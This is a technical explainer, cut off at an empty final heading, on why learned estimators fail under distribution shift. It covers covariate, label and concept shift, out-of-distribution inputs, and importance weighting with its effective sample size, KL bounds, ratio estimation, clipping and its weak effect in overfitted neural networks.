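# Why learned estimators mispredict on inputs unlike their training data

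## Learned estimators, training distributions and distribution shift

A learned estimator is a function that takes an input x and predicts an output y, using adjustable numbers, called parameters, that have been fitted to examples. Image classifiers are learned estimators, as are weather models fitted to decades of past weather and reward models, which predict how highly a person would rate a chatbot's answer. Before an estimator is put to use, its developers usually know how well it does on inputs like its training examples. They know much less about how it does on other inputs, where it can be badly wrong with no outward sign. A difference between the data an estimator was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

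*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives a simple example of a model fitted to points on a sine curve with x between −π and π. The model follows the curve within that interval, but its predictions diverge from the curve outside it because no training points constrained them there.

### Fitting and held-out error

The standard theory treats the training examples as independent draws from a probability distribution p, the training distribution. Fitting also needs a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on each mistake. For a temperature forecast it might be the squared error in degrees; for a classifier, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one (in practice classifiers train on a smooth substitute). The training procedure adjusts the parameters of the function f to make its average loss on the n examples small. That average is the empirical risk:

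(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) explains that the empirical risk is a substitute for the expected loss over the whole distribution p, which nobody can compute. The empirical risk tends to underestimate the expected loss because the training procedure picked the parameters to make these n losses small. Developers therefore hold some examples out of training and measure the loss on those.

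Held-out error is a good measure of a classifier's error rate under p, provided the held-out examples are drawn from p. If a classifier mislabels 2% of 10,000 such images, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, and its true error rate under p is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. Ten million more images from p would narrow this interval but would give no information about the error rate under any other distribution.

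### Risk under p and under q

Let q be the target distribution, the distribution of inputs when the estimator is in use. Both p and q have densities. A density p(x) is a function whose integral over a region is the probability that a draw lands there. Its value at a point is not a probability and can exceed 1. The support of a distribution is the region where its density is positive.

Now write L(x) for the expected loss of f at input x, and suppose for the moment that the right answers do not change between training and use. The risk, or expected loss, is then one integral for each distribution:

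R_p(f) = ∫ L(x) p(x) dx

R_q(f) = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx

R_p and R_q average the same loss L and differ only in how they weight it. A region A where p is zero contributes nothing to R_p, however large L is there, so f's errors in A affect neither the training loss nor the held-out test loss. Its contribution to R_q is the integral of L(x)q(x) over A, which can be most of R_q. Suppose 10% of target inputs fall in A, and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs elsewhere and 90% of inputs in A. Then R_p is 1%, while R_q is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%, and about nine tenths of that comes from A. Squared error has no upper limit, so A can hold a much smaller share of target inputs and still add a lot to R_q. If one input in a thousand has a squared error of 1,000, it adds 1 to the average.

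Fitting the training data better does not remove the difficulty. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* with two labelling rules that give opposite labels to every input in a region A and agree everywhere else. The training distribution p produces no inputs in A, so the training data are identical under both rules, and a learner that sees only those data returns the same function. That function mislabels each input in A under one rule or the other. Its error rates on A under the two rules therefore add up to at least q(A), the share of target inputs that fall in A, so under at least one rule its error is at least half of q(A).

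The proof concerns only guarantees over every possible labelling, and the actual labelling need not be the worst one. A learner restricted to periodic functions could correctly extend the sine curve from a single period. But only the assumption of periodicity would justify its predictions outside that period, and the data between −π and π cannot confirm that assumption for the rest of the line.

When people describe a real input as outside the support, they generally mean that the training set contains nothing near it, which is looser than the definition in the proof. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so strictly nothing lies outside its support. A region inside the support can also be missing from the training set. If it has probability one in a million under p, a training set of a million examples has about a 37% chance of containing nothing from it, and the fitting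 procedure then has no examples from that region, just as if its probability were zero.

### Logits and softmax confidence

A classifier with K classes computes one real-valued score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits, z₁ to z_K, into positive numbers that add up to one by dividing exp(z_k) for each class k by the sum of exp(z_j) over all K classes. The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence, which many systems display as the probability that the prediction is right.

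Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 99.7%, and so do logits of 2, −4 and −5, because only the differences between logits matter. Zhao concludes that softmax values are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. An input that resembles no class much can still get 99.7% if it resembles one a little more than the rest. On p, a well-calibrated classifier is right on about 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence, but nothing in the fitting extends that to q. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related complaint about the many OOD detectors (rules that raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs) that rely on such a classifier's uncertainty. A classifier's uncertainty between cat and dog does not establish whether the picture shows an animal at all.

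### Covariate, label and concept shift

So far only the inputs have changed. In general, p and q are distributions over input-output pairs, and researchers name the kinds of shift by what stays fixed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) discusses a task that can illustrate them all, in which x is a magnified photograph of a pigmented patch of skin and y is the biopsy result, melanoma or not.

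Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so the labelled photographs in the training set include few ordinary moles. If a clinic then runs the classifier on every mole of every patient, the mix of photographs is very different. Any given photograph still carries the same chance of melanoma, because the decision to biopsy depended on appearance alone. In this situation, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. The ideal predictor therefore stays the same too, but a real one can still fail, either because the training set has almost nothing like the new photographs or because the model is too simple to fit every photograph and its fit favoured those common in training. The usual remedy for too simple a model is to weight each training example by its importance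 weight, q(x)/p(x).

Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes but p(x|y), the appearance of each class, does not. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, then used in a clinic where one lesion in a hundred is a melanoma. If a photograph is of a kind nine times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions, the chance that it shows a melanoma is 90% in the training set. In the clinic, the odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A classifier that still reports 90% has learned its training distribution correctly. Someone who knows the new prevalence, perhaps from an epidemiological study, can correct the estimate with Bayes' rule. A correction for covariate shift would leave the error in place because it assumes that p(y|x) stays the same, and here p(y|x) fell from 90% to about 8%.

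Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. Pathologists at another hospital might apply a stricter criterion for melanoma and label the same photograph differently. As with label shift, L(x) differs between the two integrals, and an estimator can fail even on inputs that are common in its training set. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the criterion changed; someone may have to relabel the data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when models mispredicted hospital occupancy as admissions shifted towards high-risk patients and people with milder illnesses stayed away.

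Training data and the data a model is later used on usually differ in more than one way. In another example from Castro and colleagues, a research team trains a prostate-cancer model on high-resolution 3-tesla scans of mostly younger men, and hospitals then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. Both the patients and the image quality differ, and where the two are correlated, the model may learn that image quality predicts cancer.

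### What counts as out of distribution

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution q other than the training distribution p. Strictly, this depends on the input's source, since the same photograph could come from either distribution where p and q overlap. In ordinary use, the term covers several situations, which the traffic-sign reader in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) helps to distinguish.

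A rare sign that appears in a handful of training images is inside the support. The model has some evidence about it, only too little, and because such signs are rare, errors on them barely move the average loss. A common sign at night is a different problem if every training image dates from daytime: the correct answer is on the model's list of classes, but the image lies outside the support. And a Chinese sign with no European counterpart, shown to a car built for Europe, belongs to a class the model has never seen. Softmax still distributes a total of one among the European signs, so every answer available to the model is wrong. (Some authors, Hodge and colleagues among them, count the arrival of new classes as label shift. The narrower definition keeps the set of classes fixed.)

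Some failures occur on familiar data. Hodge and colleagues also describe a sign that the model never learned to recognise because of the training settings, which is a gap in the model. Unfamiliar inputs can be close to the training data. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a training set can have holes, where one variant of a class is missing although the variants around it are present.

All these cases depend on a choice of reference distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, says that this choice depends on the application, since some uses need to detect new kinds of objects and others any change in the inputs. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their progress is limited to certain cases.

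Choosing which data to treat as the training distribution is especially hard for language models, because they are trained in stages. Developers first fit the model to an enormous mixture of text (pretraining), then train it further on much smaller collections of instructions, ratings and refusals. A harmful request in an obscure dialect might resemble plenty of the pretraining text but nothing in the later data, so whether it counts as OOD depends on which stage is used for comparison. Outsiders mostly do not know what the pretraining mixture contains. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to judge what the model still needs to learn in later training.

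One way to be sure which inputs are new to a model is to train it on fully known data. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small character-level language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes. They then put typos into a chosen percentage of the words. Typos were new to that model, whereas a commercial chatbot has certainly seen them in training.

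### How the problem entered AI safety

Statisticians had worked on distribution shift for years before it became a topic in AI safety, largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). When the paper came out, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most public discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The group wanted to tie that discussion to machine-learning research that people could start on. The paper deals with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and lists five research problems, the fifth of which is robustness to distributional shift. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might use harsh chemicals in the office because they had worked well on factory floors, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it had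 never met one before.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats silent failure as the most worrying result of distribution shift. It reports first-hand observations of speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and then transcribed noisy speech wrongly with high confidence. If a medical classifier makes errors with high confidence, those cases are never flagged for human review. An agent controlling a power grid could confidently misread a region as short of power and overload the grid. Safety checks can also fail silently when they rely on learned estimators, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear.

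Amodei and colleagues set two goals for a model trained on one distribution and used on another. The model should often perform well on the new distribution, and when it performs badly there should be some signal of that, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person. They were sceptical of relying on covariate shift, an assumption they called very strong and untestable. Checking that p(y|x) has stayed the same requires correct answers from the target distribution, and those are usually missing. They described most machine learning as having an implicit contract, a term from software engineering, under which a system need only perform well if the training and test distributions are identical. They wrote that this condition is "difficult to check and rare in practice".

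### Theory, experiment and observation

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions and what no method can guarantee without them. The argument about region A applies to every possible learner, but we cannot use it to calculate how wrong a particular network will be on a particular photograph.

That requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers choose both distributions, know the correct answers for both, and can change one thing at a time, as with the typos. The results cover only the shifts researchers tried, and even for those shifts, averages can mislead. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that splitting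 up the shifted data reveals large, coherent subsets where this pattern does not hold.

Systems in use meet the real target distribution, including changes that no experimenter would have thought of, but their results are hard to interpret. Several things change at once, the training data may be secret, and the correct answers arrive late or only for some cases. A clinic, for example, learns biopsy results only for the lesions it decided to biopsy. A recorded failure proves that the failure can happen, though it rarely isolates the cause, and a lack of recorded failures is weak evidence that none occurred where nobody could have noticed them.

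## Theory: importance sampling and the correction of covariate shift

Under covariate shift, R_p and R_q average the same loss L(x), so we can try to estimate R_q from labelled examples drawn only from p by giving some of them more weight than others. This technique, importance sampling, dates from the early 1950s and is still the standard correction for covariate shift. It works well when p and q overlap substantially. The same mathematics gives a measure of how quickly a training set becomes less useful as q moves away from p.

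### The identity and its support condition

Write E_q[f] for the average of a function f over inputs drawn from q, and E_p[f] for its average over inputs drawn from p. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the integral gives

E_q[f] = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ f(x) (q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx = E_p[w f]

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. If night-time photographs are three times as common in use as in training, each one in the training set counts as three. The estimate of E_q[f] from n training inputs is (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

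The identity divides by p(x), so it requires p to be positive wherever q is. The earlier classifier errs on 1% of ordinary target inputs and on 90% of the tenth that fall in a region A, where p is zero. Its true error is therefore 9.9%, but even with unlimited data from p and exact weights, the weighted estimate settles at 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.9 under p, whereas setting f = 1 in the identity shows that they should average one. But practitioners often know the ratio only up to a constant, so they divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This forces the normalized weights to average one, which hides the problem, and the estimate becomes 1%.

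### Effective sample size

Even with full support, the estimate is unreliable if a few examples carry most of the weight, because it then depends mostly on those few. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ = w(xᵢ). It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that for large n it is approximately n / E_p[w²].

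Two bell curves show how fast it can fall. Let p be N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let q be N(m,1), the same curve moved m standard deviations to the right. Then

w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)  and  E_p[w²] = exp(m²)

so the effective share of the sample is exp(−m²). That is 37% for m = 1, 1.8% for m = 2 and 0.012% for m = 3. A training set of 10,000 examples is worth about 3,700, 180 and 1 respectively.

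For m = 3, half of all target inputs lie above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 training inputs do. The largest training input is typically about 3.8. Its weight is about 1,000, a tenth of the expected sum of all 10,000 weights, so a wrong label on that one input could badly distort the estimate.

The effective sample size computed from the weights in a sample can be much larger than this. Most of E_p[w²] comes from inputs near x = 6, and a sample of 10,000 contains none, so the computed figure for m = 3 would typically be a few dozen instead of 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, object on similar grounds to judging an estimate by a variance computed from the same sample. A low computed value is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a high one is little reason to trust it if the sample has missed the region that matters.

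### KL divergence and the number of examples needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis instead measure the distance between p and q by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over target inputs:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log w(x)]

KL(q‖p) is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite when q gives any probability to a region where p gives none. It generally differs from KL(p‖q). For the two bell curves, log w(x) = mx − m²/2, whose average over q is m²/2.

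The main result of "The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) is that about exp(KL) training examples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution q from the training distribution p. A typical target input is about exp(KL) times denser under q than under p. The region that holds most target inputs therefore holds only about exp(−KL) of the training inputs, so it takes around exp(KL) draws from p to get even one input in that region.

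| Shift m | Effective share, exp(−m²) | Worth of 10,000 examples | KL, m²/2 | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 90 |

The precise theorem has two halves. Write L for the KL divergence. With n = exp(L + t) examples, the expected error of the estimate is at most

‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2))

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f over q and P is a probability over target inputs. With only n = exp(L − t) examples, the theorem takes the simplest possible function, f = 1, whose true average is 1. The probability that the estimate reaches even 1 − δ is then at most

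e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Suppose the target differs from the training distribution by one standard deviation in each of 100 independent coordinates. The total shift is √100 = 10, L is 50, and log w has a standard deviation of 10 over target inputs. With t = 30, the sample has about 485 million examples. The bound gives at least an 86% chance that the weights average less than one half, although their expected value is one. The true probability is higher, since Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bounds.

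The figure exp(KL) is accurate only to within a factor set by the spread of log w. For m = 3 that spread is 3, and exp(4.5 ± 3) runs from about 4 to about 1,800, so the 90 in the table is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rule becomes more precise for large shifts, because KL grows with m² and the spread only with m.

For m = 3, the table suggests two possible sample sizes. An effective sample size of 1 takes exp(9), or about 8,100 examples, while exp(KL) is 90. Sanz-Alonso and Wang use the larger quantity, ρ = E_p[w²]. They cite earlier proofs that for any f between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/n. A sample large enough to make this bound small guarantees a small error, but it can be far larger than the estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that uses tosses of a fair coin in place of tosses of a biased one. If the biased coin lands heads 75% of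 the time and each example is a run of 100 tosses, ρ is about 4.9 billion and exp(KL) about 480,000. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also prove that a sample of order ρ is necessary in some limiting cases, but their proof requires that w not vary too much over target inputs, and large shifts between normal curves violate that condition.

The KL divergence can be small even when E_p[w²] is infinite. Suppose the training and target inputs are both normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in training and 1.5 in the target. KL is then only 0.22, yet E_p[w²] is infinite. A modest sample will usually give a decent weighted average of a bounded loss, but occasionally an extreme example will have an enormous weight and dominate the result. A target population that is merely more varied than the training set can therefore make the estimate unreliable, even if its average member is the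 same.

### Many small shifts

When coordinates are independent, their log weights add, and so do their KL divergences. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one coordinate has a KL divergence of 0.045 and reduces the effective sample size to 91% of the actual size. Most people would struggle to see such a shift in a histogram. The same shift in each of 100 coordinates has a KL divergence of 100 × 0.045 = 4.5 and reduces the effective share to 0.914 to the hundredth power, or 0.012%. A shift of 3 standard deviations in a single coordinate gives the same two values.

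A target distribution can therefore look familiar in every measured variable and still be far from the training distribution in the sense that matters for weighting. Sanz-Alonso and Wang review the extreme case, weight collapse, in which the largest share of the weight held by any one example tends to 100% as the dimension grows, unless the sample grows exponentially with it. They also caution that variables in real data are often strongly related or unimportant, so a problem with millions of variables can behave like one with far fewer. The pixels of a photograph, for example, are strongly dependent, so multiplying a per-pixel KL by the number of pixels would overstate the distance.

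### Fitting with weights

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in the training and test distributions, so by the importance sampling identity, the average of w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) over the training distribution equals the test risk R_q(f). Training can then minimise the weighted empirical risk, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), instead of the unweighted one.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when this helps. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that maximise the sum of the log probabilities of the observed outputs. Shimodaira multiplied each term by a weight and asked which weights give the best predictions on the target as the sample grows. The best weights are q(x)/p(x) if the model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters gives the true relation, and all equal if the model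 is correct.

Suppose the true function is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly over [0,1]. The straight line that minimizes squared error is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180. If the target inputs are instead spread evenly over [0.5,1], the importance weights are 2 for training inputs in that half and 0 for the others. The weighted fit is 1.5x − 0.542, which reduces the mean squared error on the target inputs from 1/180 to 1/2880. No straight line can match the parabola everywhere, so the weights only change where the line fits well. Over the whole of [0,1], the weighted line's mean squared error is about seven and a half times that of the unweighted line.

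A quadratic model contains the true function, x², so both the weighted and unweighted fits recover it. The weights are then unnecessary, and they increase the error when the measurements are noisy. If the noise has variance σ², then for large n the average squared error on the target is about 3σ²/n for the unweighted quadratic and 6σ²/n for the weighted one, because weighting discards half the data.

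Even for the straight line, weighting reduces the target error only when there is enough data. Noise with standard deviation σ adds roughly 2σ²/n to the target error of the unweighted line and 4σ²/n to that of the weighted one, where n is the number of training examples. When σ is 0.5, the two errors are equal at about 100 examples. Shimodaira found the same in general. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio, and they can be selected with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss from the sample.

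When the target inputs lie in [1,2], every training input has q(x) = 0, so the weighted sum to minimise is zero for every line and can't be used to choose one. That leaves the unweighted line, which predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Its mean squared error over [1,2] is about 240 times its training error. The quadratic would do well there, just as a periodic model could extend the sine curve. What a neural network computes in such a region depends on its architecture and training.

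Weights can also correct the held-out error. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe a form of cross-validation that multiplies each held-out loss by q(x)/p(x). In theory, the resulting estimate is almost unbiased, but they cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates of target error were consistently too low. Missing the rare examples with large weights would produce this kind of error. Most samples contain too few of these examples and a few contain far too many, so the estimate can be right on average but too low most of the time.

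### When unweighted fitting is best

Shimodaira's result for correct models was asymptotic, and it compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. A cleverer method might still have beaten it on a finite sample. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, closed that gap for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. Once the sample is large enough, unweighted maximum likelihood has a target error, in excess of the unavoidable part, of about

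Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) / n

up to constants and a logarithm. No other method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. I_p and I_q are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply outputs at inputs from p or from q pin down the parameters. The inverse of I_p describes how uncertain the parameters are after training, I_q describes how much errors in them matter on the target, and the trace Tr adds up the combined effect. The density ratio appears nowhere, and it may be unbounded.

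If the model is correct, the true parameters give the best prediction at every input, so they also minimise the average loss over any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024) gives this argument in *Lecture 3*. Prediction accuracy then depends on estimating the parameters precisely, which is harder when data are discarded or down-weighted.

In a linear regression through the origin with d independent inputs drawn from N(0,1), and a target distribution whose mean is shifted by a vector α, the trace is ‖α‖² + d. Shifting 100 coordinates by 0.3 each raises it from 100 to 109, so the error grows by 9%. The same shift reduces the effective sample size of a weighted estimate to 0.012% of the original, a factor of about 8,100. With one input and a shift of 3, the error grows tenfold, and the effective sample size again falls to 0.012%.

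That advantage comes entirely from assuming that one straight-line relation holds from the training data to the target. The data cannot confirm this assumption where p has few examples. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some misspecified cases unweighted fitting converges to the wrong parameters however much data it has, while weighted fitting converges to the right ones. They also show that weighted fitting can be the best possible method, but only for specially constructed problems with a bounded ratio.

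One argument against weighting is that modern models are so large that they are nearly well specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that flexible models can be misspecified too, for example when every function in the class is smooth and the true function has a jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a penalised combination of similarity functions and covers everything from straight lines to very flexible curves. Without weights, it converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, while weighting makes it converge to the best approximation for the target inputs. A more flexible class brings these two approximations closer together, which would explain why larger models often need weights less. The disagreement is therefore about how large the remaining misfit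 is in a given problem, which a theorem cannot settle.

### Estimating the ratio

So far we have assumed that w is known exactly. In practice, we usually have to estimate this density ratio from two samples of inputs, one from training and one from use. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimates the ratio directly, because estimating each density and dividing performs poorly. Density estimation is hard in many dimensions, and a small error in a small p(x) becomes a large error after the division.

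Kimura and Hino survey the direct methods. Kernel mean matching weights the training inputs so that each function in a very large family has the same average over them as over the target inputs. Other methods choose the estimated ratio ŵ to minimize either the KL divergence between q(x) and ŵ(x)p(x) or the squared error between ŵ and w.

Another common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input probability s of coming from the target, the estimated weight is s/(1 − s). A probability of 90% gives a weight of 9, 99% gives 99, and 99.9% gives 999. An error of less than one percentage point can therefore change a weight tenfold, and this happens for the examples that dominate the weighted average. The classifier is also a learned estimator, and it has the fewest training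 examples from p where the weights are largest.

If p and q are far apart, a classifier separates them almost perfectly and learns little about the density ratio. Telescoping estimation, another method in the survey, builds a chain of intermediate distributions between p and q, estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplies the results. This can give much better weights, but it adds no labelled examples near the target, so the effective sample size stays as low as before.

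Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, separate the two problems in one equation. If R̂ is the empirical risk computed with estimated weights ŵ, then

R_q − R̂ = E_p[(w − ŵ)L] + (E_p[ŵL] − R̂)

The term E_p[(w − ŵ)L] is a bias caused by wrong weights, and more labelled data does not reduce it. The rest of the error is random fluctuation, which grows as the weights become more uneven. One method trains a network to learn the ratio under a hard constraint that the weights average one, with a penalty on large squared weights. It also gives an upper bound on target risk that is meant to hold with a stated probability. In tests, one version of the bound held less often than it should have. Its failures across data splits followed the size of the label shift, which weights based on inputs alone do not correct.

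### Clipping and unbounded ratios

A practitioner can limit the influence of a few huge weights by replacing each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap D. In the bell-curve example with m = 3, a cap of 20 raises the effective share of the sample from 0.012% to about 4%. But the cap also introduces bias, because half of the target inputs lie above 3, while inputs above 3 now carry only about 6% of the total weight. The estimate is steadier, but it describes a distribution much nearer to the training data.

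Other remedies make similar trade-offs. Shimodaira suggested, among other remedies, raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. For the bell curves, the weighted sample then represents exactly N(λm,1) instead of N(m,1). With m = 3 and λ = ½, the effective share rises to about 10%, but the model is fitted for inputs with a mean of 1.5 instead of the target mean of 3. Relative weights replace the ratio with q/((1 − α)p + αq), which cannot exceed 1/α.

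Much of the theory before 2026 assumed that the ratio was either bounded or known exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, dropped both assumptions. In one of their examples, training inputs are uniform on [0,1] and the target density is −log x, so the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. Still, E_p[w²] is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual sample size. Their method estimates the relative weight, which is bounded and therefore easier to learn, then caps it and converts it back to an ordinary ratio.

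The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. With α = ½, a true weight of 99 corresponds to a relative weight of 1.98. If the relative weight is estimated as 1.99, the conversion returns 199. Liu, Fan and colleagues prove that regression with the resulting weights learns at a nearly optimal rate if the ratio has a finite moment of order higher than two and the number of unlabelled inputs grows fast enough relative to the number of labelled ones. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, so the second condition is the easier one to meet.

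How much error a cap adds depends on the tails of the weights. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives error bounds for neural networks that use a truncated ratio. These bounds approach those for bounded ratios as the tails get lighter. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) contains a stronger lemma for very light tails. With a cap of (1 + σ)√(12 log(eN)), where N is the sample size and σ measures the spread of the weights, the weight cut off averages at most 1/N³. For N = 10,000, the cap is about 11(1 + σ) and the loss is at most one part in a trillion. But the condition is demanding, and even two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart, give weights with heavier tails than the lemma allows.

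Gogolashvili and colleagues also find that weighted regression can converge faster with well-chosen capped weights than with the exact weights. The right cap depends on how heavy the tails are, which the practitioner has to judge from a sample that may contain none of the largest weights.

### Weights in neural networks

A straight line usually can't fit every training example exactly, so weights affect which examples it fits most closely. A large neural network can often fit them all. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still have an effect in that case. They trained 17 versions of a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and they recorded how many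 test images each network classified as dogs.

Early in training the weights had a large effect. After 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost vanished, and the share of images called dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so varying the relative weights over a 65,000-fold range changed the predictions no more than changing the random seed did. BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases, behaved in the same way, though with extreme weights it took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four.

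These were class weights, which correct for label shift. Byrd and Lipton did not test ratios q(x)/p(x) that vary from input to input, but their explanation applies to any fixed positive weights. Once a classifier trained on the usual loss labels every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the classifier's scores. As the scale grows, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss. The boundary then approaches the max-margin solution, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class and so depends only on where the examples are, not on their weights.

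Two examples are enough to see it. Put one from each class at x = 1 and x = −1, and let the score be s(x − b), where b is the boundary and s the scale. With exponential loss and a weight v on the example at 1, the total loss is

v·exp(−s(1 − b)) + exp(−s(1 + b))

For a given s and weight v, the loss is lowest when the boundary b is at −ln(v)/(2s). A weight of 256 moves the boundary to −0.55 when s is 5, more than halfway to the other example, but only to −0.055 when s is 50. Training keeps raising s, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint whatever the weight.

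Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, the weights affect only how quickly the classifier approaches the max-margin direction. The approach is very slow. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound from its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Real training stops long before the limit, when the weights can still matter. If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights do help determine the final classifier, as the theory of misspecified models would predict.

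In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the result to regression with squared error and to weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs. From a given starting point, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the examples exactly, so every weighting that drives the training error to zero leads to that same set. They confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where weighted and unweighted training converged to the same parameters. They also proved a version for very wide neural networks.

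Importance weights may not help a flexible model, for two different reasons. One is that a well-specified model with enough data finds the true relation without them. The other is that weights have no effect on a network that fits every training example exactly, whether or not it has found the true relation, so their lack of effect is no evidence that the network will do well on the target distribution.

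Byrd and Lipton also tried several ways to restore the effect:

- Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) brought some of it back, since the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and puts no such limit on the scores, did not.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of the effect in a larger network, for reasons they could not pin down.
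- Removing examples of one class worked, since that changes which examples are there to constrain the boundary.

Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. But how much the weights matter then depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is, and the ratio q/p doesn't help in choosing either. Zhai and colleagues proved for their models that a penalty too small to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data makes almost no difference to the final model. A developer who wants the weights to affect the final model therefore has to accept a worse fit to the training data.

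Xu and colleagues are less pessimistic about weighting. They derive a bound on the target error of weighted networks that depends on both the margin and the distance between the two distributions, and they suggest that good weights could be larger for examples near the true boundary. Given these results, weighting is still a legitimate tool for models that cannot fit their data perfectly or that stop training before they do. This mostly describes large language models in pretraining, since they train on most of their text only a few times and no model can predict the next word with certainty.

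### Weighting in a learned representation

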